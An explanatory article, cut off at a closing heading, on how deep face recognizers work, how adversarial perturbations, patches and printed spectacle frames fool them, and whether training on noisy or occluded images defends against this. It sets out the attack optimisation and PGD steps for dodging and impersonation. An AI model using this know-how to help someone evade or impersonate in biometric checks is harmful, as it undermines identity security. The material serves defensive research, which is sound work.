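# Training deep face recognizers on noisy and occluded images as a defence, and how it holds up against adaptive attackers

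## How does a deep face recognizer work, and how is it attacked?

Face recognition is the automatic identification of people from pictures of their faces. It is used to unlock phones, check travellers at airports and search photo archives for suspects. Since the 2010s it has relied on deep neural networks, which are very accurate on good pictures but make mistakes on grainy, blurred or partly covered faces. An attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately by changing the picture in a way that a bystander would overlook or think harmless.

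One proposed remedy for both is to train the network on damaged pictures. Engineers add random noise to the training photographs or cover parts of the faces, but keep the right names attached, so that the network learns to recognize the person anyway. This prepares the network for accidental damage. Whether it also withstands damage chosen by an attacker depends on how it reaches its decision and what the attacker can change.

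### From photograph to embedding

A face recognition system works in two phases, enrolment and recognition (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*). During enrolment, the operator takes a reference picture of each person and stores a compact numerical description of it in a database called the gallery. During recognition, a camera takes a new picture, called the probe. The system computes the probe's description using the same steps as for the reference picture and compares it with the stored descriptions.

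First a detector finds the face and marks landmarks on it, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Two neural networks built for this job, MTCNN and RetinaFace, are common choices. Software then aligns the face by rotating, scaling and cropping the picture so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. Alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential recognizer from Google, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test of photo pairs, which removed about two thirds of the errors, according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026).

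The recognition network turns the aligned crop into a list of numbers called the embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), whose recipe is widely copied, uses a crop of 112 by 112 pixels and an embedding of 512 numbers. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) traces the reduction from about 2 million pixel values in a surveillance image, through five landmarks, a 12,544-pixel crop and a 512-number embedding, to a single similarity score.

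### From embedding to decision

That score is usually the cosine of the angle θ between the two embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The system declares a match if the cosine exceeds a threshold τ. Some systems use the squared straight-line distance instead, which gives the same decision for embeddings scaled to length 1 because it equals 2 − 2 cos θ (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *RobFR*).

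Setting τ trades one error against another. The false acceptance rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system takes for one person. Operators usually choose a tolerable rate, find the threshold that yields it on test pairs, and measure how many genuine pairs still pass. On IJB-C, a difficult collection of stills and video frames, the best network of Deng and colleagues accepted 95.6% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000. The US standards institute NIST, which ranks commercial algorithms, uses a default rate of one in a million. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, one algorithm, ranked 112th among more than 350, wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs at that setting. Attack research often uses a laxer threshold. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), for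 example, uses one that gives a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. A stricter threshold makes it harder to pass for somebody else and easier to go unrecognized, so attack results from different settings can't be compared directly.

Verification compares one probe with one reference, as a phone does when it checks its owner. Identification searches a gallery for the person in the probe. Kim and colleagues report that, in a NIST test that matches border photographs to visa photographs, the best systems miss the right person in only 0.13% of searches through a gallery of 12.4 million.

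A second division concerns training. Closed-set systems choose among people whose photographs they saw in training: the last layer of the network gives one score per person, and the highest score wins. Open-set systems have to deal with people who were absent from training, so they do without that last layer and compare embeddings. A border gate needs the open-set kind, since nobody retrains the network for each new traveller. Much of the research on attacks and defences uses closed-set systems with a hundred people or so. (The terms "closed retrieval" and "open search" in Kim and colleagues mean something else, namely whether the person in the probe is sure to be in the gallery.)

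Even an open-set network learns by classifying the people in its training set. A loss function gives worse answers higher scores, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. The ordinary classification loss separates the training identities but leaves each person's embeddings too spread out for comparing strangers. Margin losses correct this by making the training task harder. ArcFace takes the angle $\theta$ between a photograph's embedding and a learned centre for the right person, and adds a fixed margin *m*, so that $s\cos(\theta+m)$ replaces $s\cos\theta$. Deng and colleagues set *m* to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, and the scale *s* to 64. To get a low loss, the network must pull the embeddings of each person's photographs close together. CosFace subtracts its margin from the cosine, and SphereFace multiplies the angle by its margin. Losses of this family still give the best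 results, according to Kim and colleagues.

For people absent from its training data, one ArcFace network produced embeddings that lay on average 28 degrees from the centre of the same person's embeddings. Each person's centre lay on average 67 degrees from the nearest other person's centre.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker tries to move an embedding across that gap, either to avoid being recognized (dodging) or to be taken for a particular other person (impersonation). Both attacks change only the input picture and leave the trained network alone. They differ from spoofing, in which somebody holds up a photograph of the victim, replays a video or wears a mask. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish spoofing, which presents a fake face that is often obvious to a guard standing nearby, from adversarial perturbation, which leaves a face that looks legitimate to people.

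Tong and colleagues write the attack as an optimisation problem. For dodging a closed-set system it reads:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S(x + M\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is the attacker's picture, *y* the attacker's true identity, *S* the recognizer and ℓ the loss. The perturbation δ is the change to each pixel value. *M* is a mask, a matrix of the same size as the picture with a 1 wherever the attacker may change a pixel and a 0 everywhere else; it multiplies δ pixel by pixel. The limit ε says how large the change may be. The other three cases follow the same pattern:

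| | Closed-set system | Open-set system |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | Maximise the loss for the attacker's own identity | Maximise the distance from the attacker's own gallery embedding |
| Impersonation | Minimise the loss for the target's identity | Minimise the distance from the target's gallery embedding |

The subscript *p* specifies how to measure the size of the change. Under an l-infinity limit, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε. Under an l2 limit, the square root of the sum of squared changes may not exceed ε, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

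This formula covers both a faint perturbation of the whole image and a printed sticker. For the faint perturbation, every entry of *M* is 1 and ε is small. Tong and colleagues used an l-infinity limit of 8/255, so each pixel value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For the sticker, *M* is 1 only inside the patch and ε is 255/255, so pixel values there can change by any amount. Tong and colleagues' stickers covered about 20% of the image.

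The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. For dodging under an l-infinity limit it goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply.
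3. Move every pixel value a small fixed step α in its uphill direction.
4. If any pixel value now differs from the original by more than ε, set it back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(S(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

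An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size ε. Under an l2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For a patch, the attacker changes only the pixels inside the mask, and for impersonation, the steps lower the loss. Tong and colleagues ran 40 rounds for whole-image attacks and 200 for patches. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so a failed attack does not prove that a network is safe.

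An attacker needs access to the network's internals to compute the gradient, and an attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can send the system many pictures and learn from its outputs. Another black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, computes the perturbation on that, and relies on the tendency of different networks to fail on the same pictures. Adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence, usually start from white-box access.

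White-box attacks on undefended networks almost always succeed. Tong and colleagues tried four kinds of dodging attack (whole-image PGD, spectacle frames, stickers and face masks) on five closed-set recognizers. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result, was between 94% and 100% in all twenty combinations. They computed it as one minus the recognizer's accuracy, so a picture that the recognizer would have got wrong anyway counts as a success. This hardly matters at such high rates, but it can overstate the success of an attack on a defended network that has lost accuracy on clean pictures.

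### The spectacle frames of 2016

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) made this a practical worry for face recognition by showing an attack that used printed, patterned spectacle frames worn in front of a camera. The researchers had first perturbed whole faces on a computer, which worked every time with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, enough to hide so small a change. A physical attack therefore needs a stronger signal. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, reaches the same conclusion, because the camera has to pick the pattern up and the pattern has to survive changes of angle and light.

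Eyeglass frames can put strong colours where people expect to see an object. The frames that Sharif and colleagues used covered about 6.5% of the aligned picture and cost about $0.22 to print. They optimised the colours by gradient descent, for up to 300 rounds, over a set of photographs of the wearer. In each round they shifted and rotated the frames slightly to allow for slipping. Two extra terms in the objective favoured smooth patterns and colours that the printer could reproduce.

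Three of the researchers wore the results in tests against two closed-set networks, trained on ten and 143 people. Dodging succeeded in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and network. Impersonation varied more. Two of the six pairings of wearer and target worked in every photograph, two in about 88%, and two in about 16%. When the researchers also required the network's confidence to pass a realistic threshold, the first two pairings stayed at 100%, the middle two fell to 48% and 75%, and the last two fell to zero.

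These results come from three people in a room without exterior windows, at a fixed distance from the camera, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network. They show that the attack is possible, but give little indication of how often it would work in a street. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) later reported more robust and less conspicuous frames in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*.

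In the 2016 experiment, one wearer could not dodge the ten-person network in a single photograph with the normal frames, and reached the 80% only with larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. The researchers suspect this was because the wearer was the only person in the network's training photographs who wore glasses, so the network tended to identify any face with glasses as that person. If they are right, coverings that happen to be in the training photographs change what an attacker can do, even when nobody has added occlusions as a defence.

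### Random damage and chosen damage

The same team also tried spectacles with random colours on Face++, a commercial recognition service whose internals they did not know. For several pictures, these were enough to dodge recognition. To impersonate someone, they started from random frames and used the service's answers to improve the pattern. This worked in all four pairings they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They ran these attacks on digital pictures only. Since random damage sometimes defeats a recognizer too, a test of optimised frames should include random ones for comparison. The experiment with printed frames used photographs without frames as its baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the dodging came from the pattern and how much from covering part of the face.

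A faint change over the whole picture can shift the similarity score far more when an attacker chooses it than when it is random. A colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 values. Suppose that the score responds linearly and equally strongly to each value, and that every value changes by 8 steps. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is √37,632, or about 194, times the effect of changing a single value. An attacker who uses the gradient to choose each direction makes all 37,632 effects add up, so the total is about 194 times larger than with random changes of the same size. Real networks respond unevenly and nonlinearly, so the true factor differs, but the effects of random changes still largely cancel.

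Mądry and colleagues saw the gap in networks trained on small pictures of digits and objects. They ran PGD from random points around the same picture, up to 100,000 times for some pictures. From every start, the loss rose within a few rounds and levelled off at a similar height. Between these peaks, it was still well above its value at a random point. Damaging perturbations were therefore plentiful and easy to find by following the gradient, although a random draw would seldom land on one.

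Noise training and random-occlusion training work on random draws. For each photograph they lower the average loss over the possible changes,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\big[\ell(S(x+M\delta),y)\big],$$

while the attacker goes after the maximum,

$$\max_{\delta}\,\ell(S(x+M\delta),y).$$

The average can fall almost to zero while the maximum stays the same, because the worst changes are too rare to affect the average much, and training may never include one. Adversarial training aims to lower the maximum by attacking the network during training, and adversarial occlusion training does this with patches. Random damage takes much less computation to produce, and it can also lower the maximum if it teaches the network to rely less on any one set of pixels, but only experiments can show by how much.

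## How are noise and occlusion added to training, and do they help with ordinary bad images?

*How Image Degradations Affect Deep CNN-based Face Recognition?* (2016) compared how several kinds of image damage affect face recognition networks. Blur, noise and occlusion reduced accuracy the most, while colour changes did little harm. The paper proposed adding damaged images of each person to the training set. The basic method is the same for noise and occlusion, and it fits into an ordinary training run.

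### One round of training

1. Take a batch of photographs, each labelled with the name of the person in it.
2. Decide at random which of them to damage.
3. For noise, draw a strength, then draw a random change for every pixel value and add it. For occlusion, draw a position and a size, then replace the pixels there with something else.
4. Keep the labels. A photograph of Anna with a grey square over one eye is still labelled "Anna".
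5. Compute the loss on the batch and adjust the network's weights slightly to lower it.

Over many rounds, this minimises the average loss over people, photographs and random damage. If *w* stands for the weights and *q* for the share of damaged pictures, the goal is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-q)\,\ell\big(S_w(x),y\big)+q\,\mathbb{E}_{M,\delta}\big[\ell\big(S_w(x+M\delta),y\big)\big]\Big].$$

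The mask *M* and the change δ mean the same as in the attacker's problem, but here both are drawn at random. For occlusion, δ is the new content minus the old.

Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(S_w(x+M\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

Estimating the average loss over random corruptions takes little computation, because one random corruption per photograph gives an unbiased estimate. Finding the maximum loss requires a search. Ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) add ten gradient computations before each weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it does with random corruptions.

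### Kinds and strengths of noise

To add Gaussian noise, the software draws a number for each pixel value from a bell curve centred on zero, adds it, and clips the result to the permitted range. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. Impulse noise, or salt-and-pepper noise, turns a random share of the pixel values fully dark or fully bright. Shot noise imitates the grain of pictures taken in dim light, and speckle noise is stronger where the picture is brighter.

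*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large test of face recognizers on damaged pictures, used five strengths of Gaussian noise, from σ = 0.08 to σ = 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 to 97 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Even the weakest setting changes a typical pixel value by more than the 8 steps that Tong and colleagues allowed in their whole-image attacks, but the noise has no particular direction.

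Training noise has to be strong enough for the network to learn from it, but not so strong that it hides the face. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) offers some guidance, although it studied everyday objects rather than faces. It took a finished classifier and continued its training with Gaussian noise. A single well-chosen strength was enough. Drawing from several strengths brought no advantage and made the network less robust to damage other than noise. The right strength also helped with blur, weather and digital damage taken together, although noise training can make fog and low contrast harder to handle.

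*Training Image Derivatives* (2023) found that networks trained with a fixed noise strength (σ = 0.055) adapted to that strength. Larger networks made fewer errors on the noisy training pictures, but more on clean pictures and at other noise strengths. The best setting therefore depends on the network and the task, so a designer of a face recognizer would have to find it by testing on faces.

*SASMU* (2023) added Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise to the training images of a recognizer trained on synthetic faces. Blur alone helped more than noise alone, and using both helped most. The researchers got better results when they applied each with a probability of 0.4.

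Designers also choose what share of the training pictures to damage. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied this share for blur on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Blurring 5% of the training pictures gave most of the improvement on blurred test pictures, and larger shares added little. Performance on clean test pictures generally fell as the share rose, and it fell most with the strongest blur. If the same is true of faces, damaging a small share of the training pictures would give most of the benefit with little harm to performance on clean ones, but face researchers have usually damaged a far larger share.

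### Ways of covering a face

The simplest way to occlude a training image is to cover part of it with a blank shape. Cutout places a single-colour square at a random position. Random erasing fills a rectangle of random size and proportions with random pixel values. Both work on any kind of image.

Other recipes use objects that cover faces in real life. For *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features*, Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2021) collected pictures of sunglasses, eyeglasses, scarves, face masks, eye masks, hands, books, phones and cups. For each training photograph, their software picks one of these objects, enlarges it by a random factor between 1 and 5, and pastes it centred on a random point, so part of it may hang over the edge. On one test set, the object covered on average 19% of the picture at a factor of 1, 43% at 2 and 52% at 3. A book may end up over the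 forehead or a scarf over the eyes, which is unrealistic but gives the network a wide range of covered areas.

Face masks cover a fixed part of the face, so software that adds them to photographs has to fit them to each face. Anwar and Raychowdhury (2020) published a tool for this, MaskTheFace, in *Masked Face Recognition for Secure Authentication*. It finds facial landmarks, estimates the head's tilt, picks a mask template for that angle, and warps the template to fit six key points. It offers about 100 variations of surgical, cloth and other masks. NIST's method finds 68 landmarks and draws a wide or round mask in any colour, with low, medium or high coverage of the nose. NIST built it for testing, and *Self-restrained Triplet Loss for Accurate Masked Face Recognition* (2021) used it to make training images. *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations* (2024)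 pasted 45 mask images from the internet onto about 200,000 celebrity photographs, sized to cover about a fifth of the face.

The software sometimes places a drawn mask badly, and *FocusFace* (2021), which trained a recognizer on drawn masks, shows examples. Even a well-placed drawing lacks the shadows and folds of a real mask. *My Eyes Are Up Here* (2021) cites earlier research that questioned whether simulated masks affect recognition the way real ones do. Testing whether training on drawn masks works therefore requires photographs of people wearing real ones.

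### Before or after alignment

The designer also chooses when to add the damage. If it is added to the original photograph, the face detector has to find the landmarks on a noisy or covered face, and the resulting crop may be crooked. This is closer to what happens with a real camera, and the network learns to cope with it. But the detector misses some faces, and those pictures drop out of the training. Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018), in *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that a common detector detected only about 60% of their distorted faces.

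If the software damages the aligned crop instead, no pictures are lost and the landmarks stay accurate, but the network never trains on badly aligned faces. Either way, only the recognition network learns from the damage. The detector needs its own training, or it will reject pictures that the recognizer could have handled.

### How recognizers fare without such training

Goswami and colleagues tested five kinds of damage that an attacker can produce without knowing anything about the network. Two affected the whole picture. One drew thin black lines from edge to edge, and the other flipped one of the three most significant bits of randomly chosen pixels, which changes a pixel value by 128, 64 or 32. The other three kinds blacked out the eyes, the forehead and brows, or the area a beard would cover. The researchers damaged half the pictures in two collections and counted how many genuine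 pairs a system still accepted at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

VGG-Face, a well-known network of the time, went from accepting 54.3% of the genuine pairs in a difficult collection of snapshots to accepting 3.2% with black lines and 1.3% with bit noise. In the other, easier collection, VGG-Face's rate fell from 78.4% to 50.3% with lines, 45.0% with bit noise and 10.9% with covered eyes. LightCNN, a newer network, handled lines better, falling from 89.3% to 80.1%, but it fell to 26.7% with covered eyes. A commercial product that did not use deep learning accepted no genuine pairs when the eyes were covered.

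Goswami and colleagues call all this damage adversarial, although they used no optimisation to produce it. They report that it lowered VGG-Face's accuracy about as much as two optimised attacks did. But the optimised changes were barely visible, while the black lines and bars were obvious, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether random or optimised changes are more dangerous.

They repaired the network after training instead of changing the training itself. A detector first compares the activity in each layer with its usual average to decide whether a picture has been distorted. If it has, the system smooths the image and switches off the filters that react most strongly to distortion. This recovered between a fifth and two fifths of the lost accuracy. In the best case, LightCNN's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 61.3%, compared with 89.3% on clean pictures.

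Recognizers have improved much since then, but noise still lowers their accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested 19 networks on LFW, a standard set of 6,000 photo pairs where guessing gets 50% right. The networks got 98.2% to 99.8% of the pairs right on clean pictures, 73% to 93% under Gaussian noise (averaged over the five strengths), and 86% to 98% with random ellipses covering 5% to 25% of the picture.

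Salt-and-pepper noise was the most harmful of the 20 kinds of damage in the test, with results between 60% and 89%. Kang and colleagues give its density as 0.01% to 0.5% of the pixels, but that is only about one to 63 pixels in a 112 by 112 crop, which could hardly do more harm than their impulse noise at 3% to 27%. The figures are presumably fractions (0.01 to 0.5), which would mean the noise affected 1% to 50% of the pixels.

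Accuracy on clean pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on damaged ones. TopoFR, a 2024 network, scored 99.8% on clean pictures and 82.2% under Gaussian noise, while an older ArcFace network scored 99.5% and 93.2%. With occlusion, TopoFR did better, scoring 98.1% against 94.6% for ArcFace. The networks differ in design and training data, so these results can't show why one is more robust than another. Kang and colleagues suspect that noise lowers accuracy so much because the networks rely too heavily on fine detail.

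Digitally added fringes and glasses did less harm than most of the noise, and the 19 networks still scored between 93% and 99%. Kang and colleagues attribute this tolerance to the training photographs, which already contain many such variations. If they are right, the networks received some unplanned occlusion training, which fits what Sharif and colleagues saw with the one wearer of glasses in their training set.

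The researchers applied the damage to aligned crops, so the 19 networks did not have to find the face first. Three commercial services had to find it themselves and often failed. Under Gaussian noise, Tencent's service rejected 49% of the pictures, iFLYTEK's 72% and Aliyun's 90%. With random occlusion, the three rejected between 30% and 40%. When the services accepted a picture, they were usually right. Tencent's, for example, got 96% of the accepted noisy pairs right and 99% of the accepted occluded ones. Training the recognition network on noise would not help with the pictures that the services rejected. The harm from a rejection depends on the use. A locked door stays locked and the user can try again, but a surveillance system that finds no face fails to recognize the person.

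### Do existing defences help?

Kang and colleagues also tested ten networks with defences against adversarial perturbations. Three clean up the input by reducing the number of colour levels, randomly resizing and padding the picture, or compressing it as a JPEG. The other seven were adversarially trained on whole-image perturbations, with either PGD or TRADES, a variant that tries to balance accuracy on clean pictures against robustness. The table compares some of them with undefended networks by the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

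| Network | Clean | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Random occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.5 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 94.6 |
| AdaFace, undefended | 99.8 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 98.4 |
| Ordinary classification loss, undefended | 99.5 | 81.8 | 64.7 | 94.1 |
| The same loss, with JPEG compression | 99.5 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 94.0 |
| The same loss, with TRADES | 90.7 | 79.1 | 68.3 | 72.4 |
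| The same loss, with PGD training | 90.9 | 71.4 | 61.0 | 72.0 |

Kang and colleagues overstate the improvements even in calling them limited. Cleaning up the input made almost no difference. The adversarially trained networks scored 5 to 15 percentage points lower on clean pictures than undefended networks that used the same loss, and they also scored lower on nearly every kind of damage. In fog they scored only 56% to 61%, not far above guessing.

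The TRADES network in the table started from a lower level than its undefended counterpart but was less sensitive to Gaussian noise, losing about 12 points while the undefended network lost 18. With random occlusion, the TRADES network lost 18 points and the undefended network only 5, so training on small changes to the whole picture made the network more sensitive to a covered area.

None of the ten networks had trained on random noise or random occlusion, so the test doesn't show how well such training would have worked. Kang and colleagues suggest training on their damaged pictures as future research.

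There is little direct evidence on noise training for faces. Besides *SASMU*, *Blur Invariants for Image Recognition* (2023) reports an experiment with one photograph per person. Training on 100 blurred and noisy copies of each photograph brought the recognition rate close to 100%, but it took about four hours, while a mathematical method that needs no such copies took a few seconds. The blur was also exactly the same size in the training copies and the test pictures. Pictures from a street camera would not match the training copies this way, so the result is closer to a best case than to a prediction of performance in ordinary use.

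### Gains from training on covered faces

The before-and-after comparisons are better for occlusion. Qiu and colleagues trained a network on nearly 500,000 clean photographs of about 10,000 people, then continued training a copy on occluded versions of the same photographs. The network trained only on clean photographs got 99.4% of the pairs in LFW right when the faces were clean, 88.3% when the eyes were covered, and 81.1% when the whole upper face was covered. Covering the mouth made little difference. The 2016 study and Goswami and colleagues' results with black bars also point to the importance of the eyes. Training on occluded faces can teach a network to make better use of the parts that remain visible.

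The extra training on occluded faces raised accuracy significantly in two tests with covered faces. Qiu and colleagues then tried to improve on it with a network called FROM, which estimates where the face is covered and weakens the features that the cover has corrupted. They divided the face into a grid of 5 by 5 blocks and listed every rectangle of neighbouring blocks that an object might cover. The 225 rectangles, plus the case of no cover, give 226 patterns. They trained FROM to predict the pattern as well as the person's identity.

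Most of FROM's improvement seems to come from training on occluded faces, and little from its added components. In a harder test, the networks had to find a person in a gallery with more than a million distractors, given a photograph partly covered by an object at the smallest scale. The network trained on clean faces succeeded in 32.0% of searches and FROM in 60.8%. FROM without the pattern-naming task reached 59.3%, and in other comparisons this version was only slightly better than the plain network with extra training on occluded faces.

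FROM's extra components help more at a strict threshold. With objects covering about 43% of the picture and a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000, the plain network with occlusion training accepted 50.9% of the genuine pairs, and FROM accepted 65.0%. The test pictures in all these comparisons contained the same nine kinds of objects as the training pictures, so the results give little evidence of how well the training works on other kinds of objects.

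### Face masks during the pandemic

Mask wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic was a large natural test of how face recognizers handle occlusion. Anwar and Raychowdhury trained two FaceNet networks from scratch on the same 8,631 people. The first used about 360,000 ordinary photographs, and the second used the same photographs plus a masked copy of nearly every one. When both photographs in a pair were unmasked, the first network accepted about 86% of genuine pairs at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. With drawn masks, this fell to about 30% in the worst combination. The second network did about equally well in all combinations, and its average acceptance rate for genuine pairs was about 38 percentage points higher than the first's.

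Part of this gain may come from the thresholds. Anwar and Raychowdhury set the first network's threshold on unmasked pairs and the second's on masked pairs, which favours the second network when most of the test faces are masked.

They also tested on real masks, using 269 internet photographs of 53 celebrities and politicians. On these, the network trained with drawn masks accepted about 34 percentage points more genuine pairs than the network trained without, even though some of the real masks had textures and colours that the drawn ones lacked. This suggests drawn masks are good enough to train on. But the set contains only 424 pairs of different people, so a false acceptance rate of 0.2% allows just one or two errors, and a single odd pair can shift the threshold. The masked face recognition competition in which *FocusFace* was tested also used a small set of real masks, with pictures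 of 47 people taken on three different days.

NIST's tests are far larger, although they use drawn masks. In July 2020, NIST reported on 89 commercial algorithms from before the pandemic. Even the best failed to match between 5% and 50% of the masked faces with unmasked photographs of the same people. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms in November. NIST drew masks on photographs of travellers at the US border and compared these with photographs from applications for immigration benefits, using 6.2 million pictures in total.

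The newer algorithms' median error on masked faces was about 25% lower than the older ones', and some developers cut their error to a tenth of its earlier level. A chart of developers' progress that NIST presented at a conference shows a drop from 43% before March 2020 to 5% in July (NIST, 2020). With the largest mask, which covered about 70% of the face, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected about 5% of genuine pairs, compared with 0.3% for unmasked faces. Both figures are for a threshold that accepts at most one impostor in 100,000. Other algorithms that did well on unmasked faces rejected 10% to 40% of the masked ones.

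These figures don't come from a controlled test of occlusion training, because NIST treats each algorithm as a black box and does not know whether its developer had masks in mind. The large improvements within a few months suggest that some developers adapted their algorithms, but they may have trained on masked faces, relied more on the area around the eyes, or done something else. Ngan and colleagues also point out that their drawn masks were each a single colour, and that a real dark mask can upset a camera's exposure, which a drawn one can't.

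Error rates varied with the mask's coverage, shape and colour. For the median newer algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied the rejection rate by about 6, a mask over part of the nose by 20, and a mask reaching almost to the eyes by 30. Wide masks caused about 1.5 times as many false rejections as round ones. Many algorithms also did worse with black and red masks than with light blue and white ones, though NIST could not explain why. A training set with only light blue surgical masks would leave out variations that measurably affect error rates.

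Masks also affected false acceptances. When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, most algorithms accepted slightly fewer wrong people than they did with unmasked faces. When both did, most accepted between 10 and 100 times as many at the same threshold, plausibly because the networks treated the mask as a feature the two faces shared. Only two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept the rate roughly constant in every combination. A developer who trains on covered faces therefore needs to test pairs of different people wearing the same kind of cover. Testing only genuine pairs would miss the rise in false acceptances, which makes impersonation easier.

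### The cost on clean faces

Training on covered faces can make a network slightly worse at recognizing uncovered ones. Qiu and colleagues saw a small loss after their extra training on occluded pictures, and suspected that the network had adapted too closely to them. The loss is avoidable, since FROM matched the original network's 99.4% on the clean pairs and scored 75.3% on clean faces in the search among a million distractors, against 73.6% for the original. Anwar and Raychowdhury kept the clean photographs in the training set alongside the masked ones, and their network did about as well on unmasked faces as the one trained without masks. Keeping enough clean pictures in the training set seems to be a simple way to limit the loss.

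Another way is to use two networks. *A realistic approach to generate masked faces* (2021) retrained three recognizers on masked faces and predicted, without measuring it, that they would do worse on unmasked ones. It proposed sorting the images first, sending masked faces to the retrained network and the rest to the original. A small classifier told the two kinds apart with 99.4% accuracy.

In *MGFace*, Che, Trinh and colleagues (2026) froze the recognizer instead of retraining it, and added a small classifier that decides whether the probe face is masked. If it isn't, the system compares embeddings as usual. If it is, the system uses the embeddings to pick the 100 most similar people in the gallery, then reranks them by comparing only the upper half of the face, patch by patch. With FaceNet as the recognizer, the top result was the right person for 70.2% of masked faces, up from 59.5%,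 and for 95.6% of unmasked faces, the same as before.

This causes almost no loss of performance on clean faces, but it works only when the cover is in the expected place. Che and colleagues note that the fixed choice of the upper half may fail with sunglasses, which cover the area the system relies on. They also tested only drawn masks.

*MoDE* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) repaints the covered part of the face several times in different ways, using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The recognizer then compares the original and each repainted version with the gallery, and a small trained network sets the weight of each comparison. The benefit levelled off at four or five repainted versions.

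With ArcFace as the recognizer, this raised the share of correct top results from 64.6% to 71.4% on masked LFW faces and from 23.2% to 31.9% on another set of masked celebrities. On photographs of 44 volunteers in real masks, the share rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. But on 873 occluded celebrity photographs from the internet, it rose only from 22.0% to 22.5%, and with FaceNet it fell from 8.6% to 7.6%. The generator fills the repainted area with what a face might look like there, which may not resemble the actual person.

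Neither *MGFace* nor *MoDE* compares its method with the same recognizer trained on covered faces, so it remains unclear which approach works better. Fan and colleagues tested FFR-Net, a network designed to correct the features of masked faces. It scored 96.6% on the volunteers, compared with 89.8% for plain ArcFace, but 46.7% on the masked LFW faces, compared with 64.6% for ArcFace. The two networks differ in more than their preparation for masks, but the reversal shows that a good result on one set of covered faces is weak evidence of how well a network will do on another.

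## What does a fair test against an adaptive attacker require?

Tests on noisy, covered or masked photographs measure how well a recognizer handles damage that nobody designed to fool it. An attacker searches for failures on purpose and needs only one, which random testing can easily miss. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, if a system fails in one random case out of a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

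The attacker may also know about the defence. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and they keep secret only what is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues accept random noise as such a secret if the system generates new noise for every picture and the attacker knows how it does so.

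In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker gets to design a new attack. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that in computer security, "adaptive" can also describe an attacker who refines an attack by repeatedly querying the target. Sharif and colleagues' query-based attack on Face++ was adaptive only in this second sense.

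A well-known attack run with its usual settings may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness, because its inventors tuned it against older systems. A fair test therefore requires the evaluator to investigate why the attack fails and try to repair it.

### Stating the claim

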